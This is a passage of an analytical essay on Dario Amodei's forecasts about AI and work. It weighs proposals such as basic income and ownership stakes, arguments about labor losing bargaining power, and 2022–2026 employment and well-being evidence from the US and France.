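Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Amodei's essay in *AI #86*, an October 2024 issue of his newsletter. He calls comparative advantage "pure cope" as a long-run answer. In his view, people can get by only if they keep control of resources, sell services that buyers specifically want from humans, or receive resources because society decides to provide them. He is reasonably confident that people will have enough if humans keep a large share of all resources indefinitely. But humans as a group could own everything while most individuals owned nothing, so people would still have to settle how to divide the resources.

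In the 2024 essay, Amodei suggests four possible arrangements and concedes that all of them have problems. None gives ordinary people a stake in AI. He first proposed that in June 2026, through universal capital accounts.

The first is a large universal basic income, which he suspects would be only a small part of the solution. It would work through familiar politics, with a legislature setting the amount and voters able to replace legislators if they find it too low. Private owners could keep the AI companies. But a later legislature could cut the payment, and recipients can't go on strike. Citizens of countries without large AI companies might get nothing. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough and favors giving citizens an ownership stake, for instance through a public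 wealth fund. A stake is probably somewhat safer, since a government would have to confiscate property to end it, rather than just let a payment lapse.

Amodei's second idea is a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to humans based on what the systems judge worth rewarding, a judgment ultimately derived from human values. People disagree about whether to reward effort, talent or need, so someone has to choose whose values count, and at first that would probably be the companies that train the systems. Amodei doesn't say whether the AI systems would own the wealth or hold it on people's behalf, or where a person could appeal if an AI decided she deserved little. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that governments shouldn't turn over economic policy to an AI, even one able to run it. Glenn Lockwood, in his notes on the essay, adds that no AI could predict an economy's emergent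 behavior better than people can. Deciding what every person receives is a large part of economic policy, but Amodei doesn't quite contradict himself, because many AI systems trading with each other are different from one central planner.

He also mentions "Whuffie", a running score of how highly other people think of someone, which serves as the currency in Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*. Under such a system, everyone would help decide everyone else's income. A person whose score collapsed after an unfair rumor would have nobody in particular to appeal to, and whoever ran the system could bias the scores. Collier worries about societies in which respect depends on belonging, and under this system food and housing would depend on it too.

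Lastly, humans might turn out to have economic value in some way that the usual models don't include. People would then have the best recourse, because they could refuse to sell whatever it was. But people can't plan around a source of income they haven't identified, and AI developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to supply it too.

Amodei doesn't think Anthropic should choose among these. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO says a universal basic income isn't enough*, he called the question of how to organize the economy "a conversation among humanity", one that no single person or company can settle. That is a reasonable limit on his role. But if most people have nothing of economic value to offer, those who own AI could ignore what they say in that conversation.

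### Bargaining power without labor

Rudolf Laine makes this worry precise in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024). He argues that capital, which includes data centers and factories as well as money, gains power as labor loses it. At present, exceptional talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he started the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, yet SpaceX, founded two years later with less money, far outperformed it. If AI could match the best engineers, anyone with enough computing power could run as many copies as they liked. The rich would then need less cooperation from other people, and talented people without money would lose their main route to influence.

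Laine applies the same reasoning to governments. A modern state competes better when its people are educated, prosperous and fairly free, and it can't ignore strikes in important industries. Once AI runs the economy and the army, those incentives disappear, and a state that spends heavily on its people may fall behind one that spends the money on more AI. AI could still create enough wealth for a generous basic income, so Laine doesn't predict hunger. His best case resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on income that few people work to produce, but hardly anyone without capital can change anything. *The Intelligence Curse*, a later essay series, includes the same argument.

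Norway also suggests that the incentives alone don't determine how a government treats its citizens. Its government collects vast oil revenues that depend on relatively few workers, and it still looks after its citizens. Retired people in many countries keep their pensions by voting, long after employers have stopped needing them. But the Norwegian state relies on its teachers, soldiers and tax collectors, and pensions have the support of workers who expect to draw one. Institutions can evidently survive when citizens lose some of their economic leverage, but no country has yet tested whether they survive when citizens lose nearly all of it. Laine notes that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies to begin with.

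In his January 2026 warning about democracy, Amodei accepted the core of this argument and added that he worried people were already losing their leverage. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US economic output in the Gilded Age, which would be around $600 billion today. Amodei put Elon Musk's at roughly $700 billion, before most of AI's economic effects had arrived, and he thinks AI could push personal fortunes well into the trillions. His remedies include philanthropy, a healthier relationship between AI companies and government, and the taxes he had already proposed. All of them depend on the very rich giving up wealth voluntarily or on lawmakers standing up to them.

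Timing therefore matters. Laine urges people to lock in the state's benevolence while they still have leverage. Anthropic's 2026 policy framework largely does the opposite. It reserves basic income and shared ownership for unprecedented unemployment, when workers would have the least power to insist on them.

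## What employment figures and studies of life without work show

How long workers keep their leverage depends on how soon employers stop needing them, and Amodei has made a checkable forecast about this. In May 2025, he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, so by May 2030 at the latest. According to the article, he and others expect companies to stop creating jobs and stop replacing people who leave before they replace existing staff with AI. If that is right, the first signs should appear in hiring, and unemployment could stay low for some time.

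Employment data can test this forecast and the 2024 essay's more hopeful claim that people will keep an economic role in the short run, but not what the essay says about the long run, because AI doesn't yet do everything cheaply.

### Steady unemployment, weak hiring

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune that McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that customers use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen more in the first group than in the second.

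The analysis appears to update a study that McCrory and Maxim Massenkoff published at Anthropic in March. They scored each occupation by roughly how much of its working time goes to tasks that AI could speed up and that people already use Claude for at work. A task counted in full if Claude fully automates it and half if Claude assists a person. Computer programmers scored 75%, while 30% of the workforce, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Massenkoff and McCrory then used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment in the zero group. The gap between the groups hardly changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

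Their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so it would have caught anything like a recession for office workers. They also calculate that if everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. Amodei forecasts a shock of roughly that size, but nothing close to it had happened by mid-2026. McCrory doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by mid-2027 either. His reason is that Claude hasn't taken over all the tasks in any occupation, and people still have to direct the work and catch mistakes, which is close to Amodei's own short-run argument. His conclusion is convenient for a company that sells Claude, but the unemployment figures come from the government and other economists can check them.

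Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, count people in jobs instead of people looking for them. They use records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of American firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and sort occupations into five groups by how much language models could speed up their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people employed in the exposed groups at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those groups had grown as fast as the others. About half of this 19% shortfall is jobs that were never added. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6%.

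The two results are compatible. Young people in exposed occupations make up less than 6% of the employees in the ADP sample, so losing 11% of them takes at most about 0.6% off total employment. The losses also come from weak hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave them. A graduate who never got her first programming job has no previous occupation on record, so the household survey can't count her as an unemployed programmer. If she has gone back to school and isn't looking for work, she isn't counted as unemployed at all. Massenkoff and McCrory looked at hiring directly and found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen 14% since 2022, though the estimate was only just statistically significant.

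It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls by half, from 18 percentage points to 9. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, the gap is 8 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps something else has hurt graduates, or perhaps AI has, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. Other evidence points to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist them. AI is probably part of the explanation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right to call their results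 descriptive.

Official records show a similar decline, so it isn't limited to ADP's customers. *You’re (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, covers workers aged 22 to 24 in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Their employment fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But hiring dropped immediately, which slightly weakens the case that AI was the cause, because few employers could have reorganized around a chatbot within months.

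French employers have also cut back on hiring young people. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), compares permanent hires across occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell 28% between November 2022 and March 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. The gap shrinks with age, as it does in the United States. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) puts it at 20.8 percentage points for the young and 3.8 for an older group.

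The French figure of 28% measures the fall in new hires, so it isn't directly comparable with the American 19%, which measures people in work. Departures have also fallen, by 23% among young people in the exposed occupations. If a group of employers used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, they would now hire 72 and lose 77, so their staff would shrink by only five a year. Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. In ProMarket, Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues likewise report little loss of jobs overall but slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work.

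French companies expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais's survey of about 7,000 firms. The firms don't expect their selling prices to fall much, which weakens Amodei's argument about the last 10% of a job, since demand is less likely to grow enough without lower prices. The French Treasury (DG Trésor), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), considers the net effect still uncertain because productivity gains could also raise demand for labor.

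Amodei's forecast runs until 2030 and could still prove right, but job losses so far are well behind it. By June 2026, young Americans in occupations exposed to AI had lost about a tenth of their jobs, compared with the half he forecast. Their shortfall relative to their peers grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months, and at that pace it would reach about a third by May 2030. Amodei would object to this linear projection because he expects AI to improve faster and faster, and a model that could do a junior analyst's whole job might quickly increase the losses.

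So far, the 2024 essay's short-run claim holds up for people who already have a career, but less well for people trying to start one. The parts of a job that AI can't do often take experience, which junior staff have usually gained by doing the routine work first. If employers automate the routine work and stop hiring juniors, they may eventually run short of people who can do the rest.

### Out of work, retired or rich

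Testing Amodei's claim that people can find meaning without economic value requires evidence about people without paid work, but most studies of them measure satisfaction or mental health rather than meaning. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, a response to the economist's chapter on well-being after transformative AI, Marinescu distinguishes income, happiness and meaning. Across countries, life satisfaction rises by about the same amount each time income doubles, but people in richer countries are less likely to find that life has meaning or purpose. These are only correlations, and rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, such as how religious they are. They are still a reason not to assume that a satisfied person has found meaning.

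Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009), in *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health*, combined the results of more than 300 studies. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. The average difference in mental health was about half a standard deviation, which means the typical unemployed person had worse mental health than roughly 70% of employed people. Some of that gap exists because people in poor mental health find it harder to keep a job, but studies that follow the same people over time indicate that losing a job also harms mental health.

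Marinescu points out that job loss raises mortality, and she takes this as a sign that being without a job is bad in itself. That inference seems hasty because, as she also says, people who lose their jobs tend to earn less afterwards. The extra deaths could come from lost income, lost purpose or both.

A German study, *Changing Identity* by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014), comes closer to separating the two. It followed people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. They had no job before or after, so their daily lives changed little, yet they became substantially more satisfied. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied afterwards as before. Hetschko and colleagues think the difference arises because society expects an unemployed man of 60 to be working, but no longer expects it once he counts as a pensioner.

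This is probably the best evidence for Amodei's view that people can break the link between economic value and self-worth. If much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet an expectation, that misery might fade once nobody could meet the expectation. But pensioners have usually worked for decades and are respected partly for that, while a 22-year-old who never gets a first job would have no such record. Many pensioners also look after grandchildren or a sick spouse, so they may still be needed after they leave paid work.

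Lottery winners are a better test of what money does by itself. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who hadn't won them, and the effect lasted for more than a decade. Much of this effect came from satisfaction with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Most Swedish winners keep working, though, so the study can't show how they would have fared with the money but no job.

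Marinescu thinks meaning depends more on a person's attitude than on the work itself. Her example is Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care and enjoys music, trees and small acts of kindness. She uses him to answer two worries of the philosopher John Danaher, that automation would cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, and that it would take away their chance to contribute to others. Hirayama escapes both problems, but he has a job, and people use the toilets he cleans. If a robot cleaned them first, he could keep his attitude and still lose what he is proud of. Marinescu also doubts that people would find meaning automatically. Wages now give them a reason to get up and do something, and she warns that a world without work might have nothing similar to guide them toward what they care about.

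### A thousand dollars a month

Marinescu thinks lost income is the easier thing to replace, and she cites a trial in which extra money did little for well-being in the long run. In the trial, OpenResearch, funded partly by Sam Altman, gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 each a month for three years, starting in late 2020. Recipients could spend the money as they liked and didn't have to work or look for work. A comparison group of 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, received $50 each a month.

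People who got the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and the largest part of that time went to leisure. So a modest guaranteed income didn't lead most of them to stop working. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Sarah Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement was gone by the second.

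A permanent income for everyone could have quite different effects from the trial's. Recipients in the trial knew that the money would stop after three years, so few could sensibly give up a career for it. There were also too few of them to move rents or wages. If every adult received the payment, some landlords would charge more, and employers might have to raise pay for unpleasant jobs. A government would also have to collect the money in taxes, whereas donors paid for the trial. Most importantly, recipients could add the payment to their wages. In Amodei's long run it would have to replace wages, and a person tired of leisure couldn't go back to work.

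Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, which makes the dividend a better model of a permanent, universal payment. But it is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, so Alaskans still need other income.

The young job seekers, pensioners, lottery winners and people in the cash trial all lived in societies where most adults work and are expected to. Their experiences could therefore make life without work look either worse or better than it would be in a society that needed hardly anyone's work. Unemployment may hurt less when nobody looks down on it, in which case today's figures overstate the harm. But people without jobs today can also hope to find one, look back on one, or help their children prepare for one, and such a society would take those things away as well.
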